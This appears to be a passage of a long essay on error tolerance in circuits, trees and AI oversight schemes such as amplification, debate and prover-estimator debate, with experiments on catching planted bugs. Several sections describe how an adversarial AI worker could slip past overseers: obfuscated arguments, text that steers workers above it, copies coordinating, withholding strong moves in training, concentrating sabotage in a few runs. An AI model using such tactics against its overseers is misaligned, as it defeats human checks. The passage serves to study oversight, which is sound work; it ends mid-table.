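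*Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) explains why the earlier construction tolerates faults in a sixth of the gates rather than a third. A faulty AND gate can only change its output from 0 to 1, and a faulty OR gate only from 1 to 0, so only one kind of fault does harm for any given set of inputs. The earlier construction allowed for a sixth of each kind at once, although an adversary gains nothing from using both.

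Braverman and colleagues raised the tolerance to just under a fifth by setting separate error limits for the two players. In their conversation, each message points back to the sender's last message that got through, so the correct messages form a chain, somewhat like a blockchain. They also proved that a fifth is the limit for formulas of less than exponential size. Their proof uses parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are yes. Unless the conversation is very long, an adversary who overwrites a fifth of the exchange in each direction can make it look the same to one player in two situations that require different answers. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to circuits in which one gate can feed several others, but with a larger increase in size.

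These guarantees are hard to use in practice because the sizes, though polynomial, have large exponents. In the two-input construction of Kalai and colleagues, a formula with d layers becomes one with 4d + 10e layers if it has to withstand e faulty AND gates and e faulty OR gates on every path. With e = 4, a ten-layer formula, which has at most 1,023 gates, becomes an 80-layer binary tree, which can have about 10²⁴ gates.

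The theorems also assume that the inputs are correct. In the bus-lane example, the false yes came from Roadworks, an input. If 63 loyal workers had replaced Cause, they would all have passed it on.

### Inferring a root from corrupted leaves

Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, study the opposite case, in which the adversary corrupts the leaves and the combining is perfect. Their tree has t layers below the root, and every node above the leaves has d children. The root is yes or no with equal probability. Each child takes its parent's value with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the other value otherwise. A reader sees only the leaves and must work out the probability that the root is yes. The leaves are therefore many weak signs of one hidden fact, unlike the leaves of the bus-lane tree, which are separate sub-questions.

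The reader can calculate the exact odds with belief propagation, which works up from the leaves, computing the odds at each node from the odds at its children. If dε² is above 1, the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the leaves carry information about the root however deep the tree is.

Hopkins and Li compare what happens when an adversary, or chance, changes some of the leaves without telling the reader which.

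| Who picks the leaves | How many | Can the reader still find the right odds? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, which flips each picked leaf | A fixed share, below half | Yes, if dε² > 1 |
| Chance, but an adversary who sees all the leaves decides whether to flip each one (semi-random) | A share up to a constant times ε | Yes, to any desired accuracy, if dε² > C log(d/(1 − ε)) and the tree is deep enough |
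| An adversary, within a quota for every subtree of height k | At most c per subtree, with k large enough for that c | Yes, under the same condition on dε² |
| An adversary, without restriction | A share of about ε to a power proportional to t | No, if ε is small |

The first row is earlier work by others. In the second and third rows, C is a constant that depends on the required accuracy. Hopkins and Li do not give its value, so one cannot use the theorem to certify a particular tree.

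The last row is the most striking because its share shrinks towards zero as the tree gets deeper. A simple argument explains why so few leaves are enough. Taking the parent's value with probability (1 + ε)/2 is the same as copying the parent with probability ε and tossing a fair coin the rest of the time. A leaf gets its value from the root only if every step between them was a copy, which happens with probability ε^t. If the adversary flips exactly those leaves, the leaves of a yes root become indistinguishable from those of a no root. This argument assumes the adversary knows which nodes were copies. The adversary in the theorem sees only the leaves, but still needs only a share of them that falls exponentially with depth.

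Suppose ε is 0.1, meaning a child agrees with its parent 55% of the time, and each node has 200 children, so dε² = 2. A tree with three layers below the root has 8 million leaves, and about 8,000 of them connect to the root by an unbroken chain of copies. An adversary who flips those 8,000 erases all the evidence about the root. If random noise flips 10% of the leaves instead, 800,000 values are wrong, but the evidence is only somewhat weaker.

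The flipped leaves in this attack are bunched together. Of the root's 200 children, about 20 are copies, and the subtree below each copy contains about 400 flipped leaves out of 40,000. The other 180 subtrees contain none. The quota in the third row forbids this kind of concentration. An adversary under a quota may corrupt a fixed share of the leaves and choose their locations, and in a deep enough tree that share is far more leaves than the unrestricted adversary needs. The reader can still recover the right odds, because no part of the tree contains enough corrupted leaves to cause errors in the parts above it.

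For the semi-random case, Hopkins and Li compare the odds that the reader computes at each node with the odds that uncorrupted leaves would have given. The worst average gap an adversary can cause is of order ε just above the leaves, and it at least halves with every layer above that. A similar proof works for random flips, where the errors in different branches are independent. A semi-random adversary sees all the leaves and can coordinate its choices across the tree, which makes the proof difficult. Hopkins and Li leave open whether this coordination raises the threshold above dε² = 1.

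As the first section explained, a semi-random error is no worse than a random one for a single yes-or-no answer. With many answers, the adversary gains by choosing which permitted errors not to make. Suppose again that ε = 0.1, and that chance lets the adversary alter one leaf in eleven. If the adversary knows a parent's value, it can flip only the permitted leaves that agree with the parent. The rate of agreement then drops from 55% to exactly 50%, and the leaves carry no information about the parent. Random flips at the same rate would lower it only to about 54%. This matches Hopkins and Li's theorem that inference becomes impossible once the share of leaves the adversary may alter is well above ε.

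### Adversaries whose opportunities come by chance

The same distinction appears in the study of noisy decision trees. These are algorithms that make a series of queries to some data, each depending on earlier replies, some of which are wrong. They are different from decomposition trees. Goyal and Saks, in *Rounds vs Queries Trade-off in Noisy Computation*, describe three kinds of noise. In the random model, each reply is wrong with probability ε. A static adversary sets the error rate of each query in advance, up to a maximum of ε. A clairvoyant adversary knows the algorithm and which replies, including future ones, it will randomly be allowed to corrupt, and it may corrupt any of them.

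The clairvoyant adversary cannot choose where its opportunities arise, so its errors are semi-random. Algorithms that repeat each question and take the majority reply still work against it, because even if it corrupts every reply it is allowed to, the effect on any one vote is no worse than that of ordinary noise at rate ε. Goyal and Saks consider, for example, how many rounds of questions an algorithm needs to find the largest of n values when the total number of comparisons is proportional to n. If the algorithm is randomized, the number of rounds grows at the same, extremely slow rate under all three kinds of noise.

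Random and adversarial errors have different effects when an algorithm cannot flip coins. Under random noise, the algorithm can ask the same question many times and use the errors in the replies as a source of random numbers. A static or clairvoyant adversary can remove this source by making no errors, and the number of rounds the algorithm needs then grows with n.

An adversary can also act at random times but choose where to act. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) models a growing body of knowledge, such as a scientific literature or a collection of software libraries. New units arrive one at a time and build on existing ones, called their parents. Each new unit contains a new mistake with probability ε, and anything that builds on a mistaken unit is false too. With probability q, an adversary controls the new unit,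 decides whether it is wrong and attaches it to up to r parents of its choice.

The defence is for each new unit, with probability p, to check its ancestors up to k steps back. If it finds a mistake, the units on the path between them are known to be false, and no later unit builds on them. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that this eventually eliminates every error if the adversary acts rarely enough and the checks are frequent and deep enough. The number of units each check covers does not have to grow with the body of knowledge. If p is smaller than ε, some errors survive forever with positive probability, whatever the value of k. Errors can also survive forever if new units are too likely to build on units that already have many followers.

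This is the most encouraging result about adversaries who choose locations, but it does not fit a decomposition tree well. In its setting errors disappear eventually, whereas a tree delivers its root answer only once. The checks also have time to find a wrong unit because its harm spreads gradually as other units build on it, but in a decomposition tree the adversary can place an error directly below the root.

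The theorem also allows for imperfect checkers. If a check that reaches a mistake recognises it with probability p_e, errors still disappear provided that p × p_e is above the required level. But the theorem assumes that p_e is the same for every mistake and that each mistake is detected or missed independently. Disguised errors are designed to violate this assumption. If an adversary can write mistakes that checkers almost never recognise, p_e is close to zero for those mistakes, and checking more often does not help.

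### From yes-or-no gates to workers who write prose

In these results, adversaries do far less harm when they can act only in random places. Circuits tolerate a fixed rate of hostile gates in random places but not even one at the output. A reader of the broadcast tree tolerates a fixed share of semi-random corruption but only a vanishing share of freely placed corruption. Hopkins and Li point to a similar split in research on tracking a changing quantity, where no method can handle corruption at chosen times but an efficient one can handle it at random times. These results give theoretical support for assigning workers to nodes at random.

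What a faulty gate can output matters as well as its location. The short-circuit theorems can let the adversary choose any gates within the budget for each path because they restrict what a faulty gate can output. A worker who writes prose is much harder to restrict. A program could enforce the short-circuit rule exactly by rejecting any combined answer that is not a word-for-word copy of one of the answers below it. That works if the job is to select the best of several candidates, but it rules out most of what combining steps are for, such as noticing that two reports rely on the same survey and therefore count as one.

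Redundancy is also hard to apply to prose answers. Taking a majority requires deciding which answers are the same, and two honest workers rarely write the same paragraph. If a model does the matching, it adds another node where an error can be fatal, at the point the redundancy was meant to protect.

A deeper problem is that all these theorems count faults, and a fault is a departure from the one correct output. Suppose the town asks how much the bus lane shortened journeys, and the answer depends on five judgements, such as which weeks to compare and how to treat days with accidents. At each of these five nodes, a competent worker could defend a factor 10% above or below the best estimate, and the factors multiply. If chance picks high or low each time, the final figure is within 12% of the best estimate about five times in eight. A worker who picks the high figure every time overstates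 the effect by 61%. No checker can point to a wrong answer, so by the theorems' definition the adversary has introduced no faults. The damage comes from the content of the answers and from their all leaning the same way, and depends little on which nodes the adversary chooses to corrupt.

A per-path fault budget can also fail when nodes pass prose to each other. In a circuit, a faulty gate sends only a yes or a no, which cannot make the next gate faulty. In a tree of language models, a corrupted answer can contain text that steers the worker above it, whose answer then steers the next one. The adversary can then control the whole path by corrupting one node, and no design survives that, even under the short-circuit rule. A worker who writes the sub-questions can also choose ones whose honest answers give a misleading picture, which a gate cannot do because a circuit's wiring is fixed in advance.

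The negative results carry over to decomposition trees more easily than the guarantees do. A worker who can write anything can also give a plain yes or no, so it can do whatever a faulty gate can. The limit that Kleitman and colleagues proved holds even for arbitrarily powerful gates, so more capable workers do not escape it, at least on tasks with yes-or-no answers. The negative result for leaves is narrower because it depends on each child being only a weak sign of its parent. It does not apply when nearly all honest workers agree on a question and a flat vote can count their answers.

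## What the theory of oversight assumes about errors

Oversight researchers have had workers who write prose in mind from the start, so their models of error differ from those of circuit theory. In October 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted to build trustworthy AI systems out of many calls to weaker ones, distinguished two ways a worker can fail. A worker may be bad by chance, or a good worker may meet an input that reliably breaks it. He called reducing the first kind of failure "reliability amplification" and reducing the second "security amplification".

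### Three workers and a vote

The more workers a tree combines, the more likely it is that one of them will make the answer wrong. Christiano wanted to use whole trees as workers in larger trees, and after a few rounds of this, nearly every answer would be bad.

He modelled a worker as a random draw. With probability 1 − ε the draw produces an aligned worker, who behaves well on every input, and with probability ε it produces an adversary. The errors in this model are therefore semi-random.

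To reduce ε, he proposed drawing three workers independently. They discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal they approve of. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If ε is 1%, two or more of the three are adversaries about 0.03% of the time, and they win the vote. Exactly one is an adversary about 2.9% of the time. If the two aligned workers can't tell the bad proposal from the good ones, it wins one time in three, and the overall failure rate is still about 1%. In the best case, they always recognise it, and the failure rate falls to about 0.03%, or 3ε². If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.3%.

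In the best case, voting can remove more error than combining workers adds, provided that the workers are accurate enough. If each worker has an error rate of ε, ten workers have a combined error rate of about 10ε, which the vote turns into about 300ε². This is lower than ε only if ε is below about 1 in 300. Ten workers with individual error rates of 0.1% have a combined error rate of 0.03% after voting, but at 0.5% each, the combined rate is 0.7%.

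The vote works only if aligned workers can recognise good answers other than their own. Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each worker picks an answer at random. If workers with different good answers can't agree that both are good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and no amount of voting gets the error rate below 1%. Tasks with several steps are harder. If three workers have three different plans and the vote picks the first step of one plan, only its author knows how to continue, so the group depends on that worker from then on. To avoid this, the workers have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out.

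He also assumed that the workers have roughly equal abilities. A much cleverer adversary may not get its own proposal accepted, but it can still steer the choice between the other two towards whichever will fail in a way the aligned workers don't foresee.

Like any vote, the majority vote in reliability amplification fails when the workers share a weakness, and it can even make errors more likely. If a worker fails on a question 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent attempts fails 97% of the time. Reliability amplification isn't meant for questions that workers usually get wrong.

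### Inputs that break a worker

Security amplification deals with errors that an adversary can search for. Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input on which a worker fails, because the share of bad inputs is a poor measure of risk once somebody is searching for them. If the search takes exponential effort, nobody will find a bad input in practice, however many there are. He expected there to be many, because people respond badly to trickery and threats, and a model that learns to imitate people inherits their weaknesses.

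His proposed remedy was meta-execution, in which no worker ever sees the whole input. Suppose a worker fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". One worker receives a message only as a list of words, each held by another worker who has seen that word and can answer questions about it. Others work out the grammar, and someone higher up receives a description such as "a claim that X lacks property Y". The tree can then use the message without any worker having read the phrase.

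The phrase could still arise inside the tree, because workers write messages to each other and an attacker who controls the input may be able to influence what they write. Christiano proposed that workers choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker can't force any particular rare phrase with much probability. This turns an error placed by the attacker into a semi-random one, which trees tolerate far better. In a large computation the phrase will still appear occasionally by accident, and he relied on reliability amplification to handle those cases.

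He was less sure about arguments that are more convincing than they should be. Breaking an argument into steps and evaluating a description of each step may expose the trick. But an attacker might construct an argument that convinces one reader and whose description convinces the next, and so on at every level of abstraction. The tree would then be only as secure as that argument is hard to find, no matter how many rounds of security amplification were applied. Some human judgements take a few seconds and don't break down further, and an attacker could make the decisive step depend on a judgement of this kind that is wrong.

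In a later note, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. One obstacle is that small harmless steps can add up to any computation. Attackers exploit this in return-oriented programming, where they take over a machine by stringing together fragments of its own legitimate code. Similarly, an input might make a tree of well-behaved workers carry out an attacker's program, even though no worker sees anything suspicious.

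Measuring security by how hard it is to find an input that triggers a failure also assumes that an attacker has to search for one. If the worker at Roadworks has shares in the bus company, the ordinary question about roadworks triggers the failure, and the tree includes that question anyway.

### Debate as a walk down one path

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question and a person judges who won. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who had tested debate with human players, described one debater as having a tree of reasons in their head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf.

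In the bus-lane example, Alice claims that the report's conclusion follows. Bob knows about the roadworks, so he challenges Cause rather than Shorter, and then Roadworks rather than Traffic. The judge then only has to look up one entry in the register of works. In a tree with ten layers and three branches at each node, a judge who took a random path would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of reaching a single bad leaf. If Bob knows where that leaf is, he can lead the judge to it in ten choices.

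Debate doesn't require errors to be rare, because even if an adversary chooses where to put an error, the opponent can choose where to look for it. If the opponent looks and finds nothing, this is evidence that the whole tree is sound, provided the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes pointed out on the AXRP podcast that a transcript on its own needn't convince anyone, because the judge has to assume that every unchallenged answer was correct.

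Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) described what happened when people played the game. Debaters who knew some physics argued about physics problems in front of judges recruited online. To qualify, judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. In a problem about icebergs with different things inside them, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. A judge who saw one part at a time would not notice. The team's remedy was to save a copy of the debater when each statement is made. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which meaning would now be convenient. People can't be copied, so in the human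 debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead. Debaters also lost a little of their score when they chose where the debate went next, which discouraged them from repeatedly changing the subject.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can construct an argument that both sides know contains an error, although neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and no change of rules stopped the strategy.

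In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true and supporting F with two claims: that A is true, and that A implies F. Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater then splits both claims in the same way, each time with a new statement that nobody can settle. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true.

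The debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest person might make, that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found they could construct such arguments for all the physics problems they studied. Nothing at the early branches showed which half of the tree contained the mistake.

Honest arguments about the same problems were also long. In two examples, less than half of the honest tree already had around 30 nodes, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater there. An honest argument of 1,024 steps, all correct and all necessary, is therefore hard to tell from the dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says a mistake is very unlikely and the other insists there is one somewhere. A random check of one step always finds it correct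 in the honest argument, and 99.9% of the time in the dishonest one. A judge who checks 100 random steps of the dishonest argument has less than a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

This kind of error doesn't fit neatly into the table in the first section. An error at any node would be fatal, and exactly one node is wrong. The adversary chose the decomposition, but didn't choose which node is wrong and doesn't know which it is. The error is hard to find because the tree is large and each node may look ordinary.

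Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate does not reliably find flaws in large arguments. One can trust an argument only if a random search would have found any flaw, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in a claim without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident after checking it step by step.

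It is less clear how easily a dishonest debater can do this in general. Barnes told AXRP that they had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and judged from these that someone could get good at producing them with practice.

### Making the prover find the flaw

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, an honest challenger who couldn't locate the flaw had no way to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reversed this burden. Their protocol, which they first published in 2025, works like this:

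1. Alice, the prover, answers a question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into q sub-questions.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-questions, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces a set of sub-answers, and the combining rule turns them into an answer. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
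5. Alice picks the sub-question on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob can say that the claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being the false one. When Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue, it is true nine times out of ten, and Bob's 90% estimate that it is true is then off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding the false sub-claim.

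A cleverer Alice might leave patterns that Bob overlooks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average. To construct him, they start with a Bob who considers every combination of sub-answers equally likely. If some test that Alice could run separates his probabilities from the true answers by more than a margin δ, they shift his probabilities slightly in the direction the test indicates and look for another test. A standard result about such corrections limits the number of shifts to the order of 2^q/δ². Once no test works, Alice can't reliably pick a sub-question on which Bob is noticeably wrong.

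Nobody could carry out this construction, because each shift requires the true answers. But the finished Bob only applies a limited series of corrections, which he can compute by consulting copies of Alice, so he doesn't need vastly more computing power than she has. The computation he needs does grow steeply with the number of sub-questions per step, q. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two sub-questions and about a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't show whether training would find this Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training him several times as often as Alice.

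The protocol can be unfair to an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs ten sub-claims and all ten are true, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each sub-claim, so Alice has little error to expose in any one of them.

The theorem assumes that an honest Alice has a stable decomposition. A step is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if an adversary coordinates the errors.

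| Combining rule | Correct sub-answers | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if all ten are yes | All yes | 10 |
| Yes if all ten are yes | Nine yes, one no | 1 |
| Yes if any of the ten is yes | All yes | 1 |
| Yes if most of many studies say yes | Two thirds yes | 4 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of taking the majority of a set of studies. In this example, ρ is 4 whether there are thirty studies or three thousand, because an adversary has to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones.

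Stability is a worst-case condition on placement because it covers every choice of which sub-answers fail together. If a step has m sub-answers that are each fatal, its ρ is at least m, because an adversary can corrupt them one at a time. In the bus-lane tree, ρ is 1 at every step if the roadworks ended when the lane opened, and 2 at Root and Cause if they continued.

For a tree with d layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things. An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-questions, and whose decomposition is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore costs her money, so to speak. If Alice has to settle on a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer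 nearly all questions correctly. (The first version of the proof contained an error, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. A revision of July 2026 corrected this.)

Only the first of these results needs stability. If Alice's decomposition is unstable, Bob can still defeat a false claim, but an honest Alice may lose too. Stability also determines how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal. With ten sub-questions per step and five layers, a Bob who challenges sub-claims at random needs about 100,000 debates to find a single flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of 32 if ρ is 2. If ρ is 10, as in a strict chain of necessary steps, it needs as many debates as random challenges do.

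Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments, and that the paper's title was a bit misleading. She and Christiano had posed the problem of distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects the honest ones.

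Irving agreed, and said he hoped for more experiments with human debaters and for data sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, his colleague at AISI, pressed Barnes on why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He suggested that if obfuscation now only causes honest arguments to fail, that should be significant news for most people who had worried about it. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of honest arguments failing.

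They disagree less about the theorem than about how useful it is. For someone worried about adversaries, a protocol that withholds approval when nobody can find the flaw is clearly better than one that approves a false claim. How useful the protocol is depends on how often honest arguments are stable, which no theorem can establish. Barnes thought it possible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she doubted that this would always be possible, since a model may have learned things from raw text, such as how to translate a language, without having any compact argument for them.

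The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it allows Alice to be wrong on a small share of them and does not restrict which ones.

### When the judge is wrong

Every debate ends with a human judgement, which can be wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats these errors as adversarially placed. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and assumes nothing about which questions they get wrong.

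To make debate safe under this assumption, he lets Bob mark at most a fraction ε of all possible questions. If the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

Bob can't list all the questions he has marked, so Irving proposes saving a copy of him at the start, named Cliff, who decides whether to mark each question. Cliff keeps no memory from one question to the next, and a random sample of questions shows whether he marks too many. This proposal requires Cliff to have thought out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

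The limit of ε depends on which questions one counts. If judges are wrong about 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life, debaters may learn to ask only questions from that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. One could instead count the questions that trained debaters actually put to judges, which can be observed. But these questions may be very strange, and someone would have to show that people rarely get them wrong.

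Counting all questions also gives Bob too much power. Questions about one town's bus lane make up far less than 1% of everything a judge might be asked, so Bob could mark all of them, and Alice would lose even if the report were right. Wei Dai made this point in the comments, using the question of whether a particular computer program ever stops. He also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with.

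Irving offered two ways to set ε, the limit on judges' errors. Where more time and expertise give better answers, one can apply both to a sample of questions and measure how often ordinary judges were wrong. Otherwise, one can raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little. The value is then "not based on what's safe, but based on what is competitive". This second option, which he called "not amazing", gives no reason to think that judges' real errors stay within the limit.

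### Tolerating a few errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how debate could support an argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. Their imagined system does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, where developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The argument for safety rests on four claims:

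1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of mistakes stays below a limit ε during use, because debate and retraining continue.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. For the first claim, developers would have to show that the model isn't avoiding certain strong moves in training so that they don't get reinforced, and there is no robust way to show this. For the second, Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but systematic ones would remain.

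The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where the decisions a system makes before the next retraining can do only a little damage. Since Buhl and colleagues can't tell where judges go wrong, they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then suppose that sabotaging a piece of research takes at least Z bad actions, and that a calculation from ε and the number of actions shows the system can't take that many in one run.

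Whether the calculation works depends on when the errors occur. Suppose a system carries out 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes five bad actions in a run. Each run then contains one error on average. If errors fall at random, about four of the 1,000 runs contain five or more. But an adversary with the same 1,000 errors can put five into each of 200 runs. If sabotaging one run is enough, the adversary needs only five errors in a million actions, which is 1/200 of the limit. To rule out a single sabotaged run from the average error rate alone, developers would have to get ε below five in a million.

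A limit on the errors in each run would solve this, but the theorems about debate bound only an average over questions. Retraining doesn't provide such a limit either, because it leaves the errors that judges miss, which Buhl and colleagues worry about most.

They add a stricter check for the finished paper. Developers hold several debates about it and use the paper only if it passes all of them. Like repeated votes, repeated debates help only if they don't all miss the same flaw, and a disguised flaw may get past all of them.

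Resetting the datacentre prevents one run from leaving instructions for the next. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating. The copies in MAKER, for example, could have done so by sharing a tendency to fail at the same step.

Z is the smallest number of placed errors that can cause the damage. It is 1 in the bus-lane tree, and can be 1 for a research paper that depends on a single measurement, if the checks miss an error in it. Buhl and colleagues would estimate Z by having experts work through possible attacks. They note that Z could fall as the system gets more capable, and that true but slightly misleading statements might do harm over many papers even if none of them counts as an error.

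In high-stakes settings, where a single decision can be catastrophic, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating several candidate actions and debating them before acting, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. They also think it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes about serious matters, so that the remaining errors would be inconsequential. That may be true of accidental errors, since people tend to look harder at steps that obviously matter. But an adversary will look for a step that matters and that judges assess badly, so the evidence has to come from deliberately hidden errors.

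## Experiments on finding deliberate errors

Measuring how many ordinary mistakes a checker catches is fairly easy. Finding out whether it catches deliberate errors as often is harder, because someone has to write those errors first, and the result depends on how well they do it.

### Arguments about film reviews

Ought tried this with people and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, which the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using a few subclaims supported by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely that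 subclaim was to be true.

The first expert knew which claims were false, so the arguments for them contained disguised errors. Ought analysed 49 trees, 25 of which argued for false claims. In their two-level version, these trees had 207 steps, with an average of 7.5 judgements per step. Ought accepted a claim only if all of its steps passed.

Whether a step passed depended on which judgement counted when the judges disagreed and how high that judgement had to be. With the best choice of these two settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is a precision of 0.91 (the share of accepted claims that were true) and a recall of 0.42 (the share of true claims that were accepted). Judges who saw the claim without the argument did no better than chance.

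The result is fragile, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data and the judges disagreed widely. The best settings used something close to the lowest judgement on each step and required it to be above 23%. With the 25th-percentile judgement and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.49 for accepting every claim.

Under those looser settings, the procedure accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotes the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one had graduated from college. A judge who saw only the quotes could reasonably find the claim likely. The second expert could reply only with short quotes, and no short quote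 in the review said that the activists had left school.

Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed the gap between the subclaims and the claim from that step alone, but the second expert again had no quote that would point it out. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well.

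Rejecting a claim for one bad step affects honest and dishonest authors very differently. Under the best settings, a single judge could fail a step by answering 0%, and each claim depended on about 32 judgements. If judges gave sound steps absurdly low ratings 2% of the time, about 48% of true claims would fail for that reason alone. A dishonest judge could block any true claim in the same way, but could not get a false one accepted while any other judge objected.

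Someone making a false claim, on the other hand, has to get past every judge at every step. If one step is flawed and each of its seven judges independently has a 30% chance of noticing, the claim gets through only 8% of the time. The missing-evidence cases are dangerous because all seven judges see the same quotes, which leave out the fact that would expose the flaw, so their chances of noticing it are no longer independent.

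The experiment doesn't show whether deliberate errors are harder to catch than accidental ones, since Ought did not plant accidental errors for comparison. Its own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited small trees. A precision of 0.91 based on eleven accepted claims is weak evidence of what a determined author could get past the judges.

### Planted and natural bugs in code

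Code makes the comparison easier, because a bug can often be confirmed by running the program. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on two sets of bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. For the planted set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The contractors were asked to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a person had spotted while rating its answers.

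The planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones, and more severe on average. The natural set was bound to be easier, though, because it contained only bugs that a rater had already found. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code, but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did.

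A later comparison found the opposite. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models specifications for hardware designs along with correct or buggy code, and asked whether the code met the specification. For 42 of the designs, it included both a natural bug, left by a model that failed to write the code correctly, and a planted one, made by automatically changing a single operator. The 12 models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Ten of them missed more natural bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, whereas a natural bug is part of code that a model generated to look right.

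The two studies disagree because they selected their errors differently.

| Study | Planted bugs | Natural bugs | Harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
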